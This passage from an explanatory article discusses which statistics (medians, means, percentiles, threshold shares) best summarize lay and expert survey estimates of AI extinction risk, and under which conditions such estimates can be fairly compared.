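The share of people above a threshold is easy to understand and does not depend on what anyone meant by 0. It also stays the same if someone types 100 as a joke instead of 60. Its weakness is that many answers may fall exactly on the threshold, so the choice between "or more" and "more than" matters. In the ten invented answers, 30% of people said 50% or more, but only 10% said more than 50%. Similarly, in Public First's poll, 14% of respondents chose 1 in 2 or higher, and 7% chose something over 1 in 2. Thresholds between the popular numbers, such as 7% or 35%, avoid this problem, although people who typed 50 without any idea of the chance still count as holding a high estimate.

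The 25th and 75th percentiles show how widely answers vary. Two groups can both have a median of 5% even if everyone in one group says 5% and answers in the other are spread from 0% to 90%. The 45th and 55th percentiles are also worth publishing, because they show whether many people gave the median answer. If both are 5%, the same as the median, a few changed answers will not move it, but if they are 1% and 10%, the median could easily have been different.

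The quartiles alone still reveal little about the upper tail. If the AI researchers' quartiles were 1%, 5% and 20%, as the width of their interquartile range suggests, their mean could be anywhere from 6.5% to 31.5%. If the 90th percentile were also known to be, say, 50%, the range would narrow to 9.5% to 24%. A survey should therefore also publish the 90th percentile or a higher one.

### Matching the statistic to the purpose

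The median, preferably reported with the quartiles, is the natural choice for describing the typical person. No other figure has a smaller average distance from people's answers. The ten invented answers lie an average of 22.3 points from the median and 25.8 points from the mean.

The share of respondents above a stated threshold directly measures how many people hold high estimates. In 2022, 9% of machine learning researchers gave the worst outcome from AI a chance of at least 50%. In 2023, 20% of the Americans who gave Public First an estimate put the chance of extinction from AI at 50% or higher. The two surveys asked different questions, but if the questions had matched, these shares would be more informative about alarm than any average.

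Pooling opinions into one forecast is the hardest case. Researchers can compare methods on questions with known outcomes, and the differences turn out to be small:

- *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) used the first thirty forecasts on each question in a set of forecasting tournaments. Medians generally scored better than means, which the study attributes to outliers.
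- *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI systems' forecasts, combined forecasts from its three best models. The median and the trimmed mean both had a Brier score of 0.197, and the geometric mean of odds had 0.194 (lower is better). With a margin of error of more than 0.02, this is a tie.
- On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Giving recent forecasts more weight lowered the score for the mean to 0.122, a bigger gain than switching to either of the other two statistics.

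None of this settles how to summarize lay estimates of extinction. The Metaculus comparison covered only probabilities from 1% to 99%, so it included no zeros or one-in-a-million answers, and the people on such sites have chosen to spend their time forecasting. For the public, the mean is the easier summary to justify, because it barely depends on what people meant by 0 and its assumption is at least clear. An analyst who uses it should first remove answers that respondents call guesses, then show how much of the resulting mean comes from the top few percent of answers.

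Who is asked probably matters more than which statistic summarizes their answers. On the tournament's short-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. The educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Taking the median can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share.

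### Conditions for a fair comparison

Summaries of lay and expert answers are comparable only if they use the same statistic and both groups estimated the same event, by the same deadline, in the same answer format. The table shows whether the three main comparisons so far meet these conditions.

| | 2023 poll and AI researchers | Harvard audience and AI researchers | Public and forecasters in 2022 |
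|---|---|---|---|
| Same statistic published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same event | No, researchers' question included disempowerment | Yes, but the audience also had to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | Yes |
| Same deadline | Only roughly, with the 100-year version | Yes, none | Yes |
| Same answer format | Yes, percentages | No, ranges and typed numbers | Yes, percentages |

The institute's 2022 figures come closest, although the forecasters debated for months and the public only filled in a survey. These figures also show how much the format condition matters. When the public answered in percent, its median was about five times the superforecasters'. With the same people's median from the 1-in-X survey, the superforecasters' median would instead be about 114,000 times the public's.

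A survey should also report the shares who answered exactly 0 and exactly 50, and give the median with and without respondents who chose 50 because they had no idea. The share at 0 is informative in itself. Rethink Priorities estimated it at between 11.1% and 14.6% of American adults, while six of the tournament's 88 superforecasters (7%) answered 0. The survey should show several percentiles for both lay respondents and experts, so that readers can see whether a gap between medians reflects a general difference of opinion or only that the medians fell on neighbouring popular answers, such as 5 and 10.

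### Why median against median, and the case against it

When these conditions hold, the two medians are the least misleading single pair of numbers to compare. Half of each group answered at or below its median, whatever people meant by 0 or 100, and a handful of careless people in either group can hardly change that group's median. Expert surveys also nearly always publish a median, while many leave out the mean, and a small expert group's mean can depend on a single person.

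The best argument against the median is that it can fail to reflect the opinions that matter most. Imagine a public in which 51% say 1% and 49% are certain of extinction. Its median is 1%, the same as that of an expert group in which everybody says 1%, but the means are 49.5% and 1%. A government that looked only at the medians would wrongly conclude that the two groups agreed.

The median can also be the least stable statistic when the format changes. The earlier invented survey of 100 people, who answered first in percent and then in the 1-in-X format, allows a direct comparison:

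| Statistic | In percent | In the 1-in-X format | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds (0% read as 0.1%) | 2% | 1 in 215,000 | 4,300 |
| Trimmed mean (ten answers off each end) | 4.1% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Mean | 6.8% | 3.4% | 2 |
| Share answering 50% or more | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the real median fell just as far. Using the same format for both groups does not fully solve the problem either. If the 1-in-X format lowered experts' answers much less than the public's, comparisons in percent and in odds would give opposite results, even though both met every condition.

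The first objection is a good reason never to publish the medians alone. In the invented public, the 75th percentile would be 100%, and nobody who saw it would think the two groups agreed. The second objection is harder to answer. Comparing means would give a steadier ratio, but part of that steadiness may come from people who type 50 in any format because they have no idea, and experts and the public may differ in how often they do this. The median's instability is at least a sign that the people in the middle have no settled number in mind. Researchers would have to ask both experts and the public in both formats, and see whether the same group comes out higher each time, to find out whether the gap between them is real.
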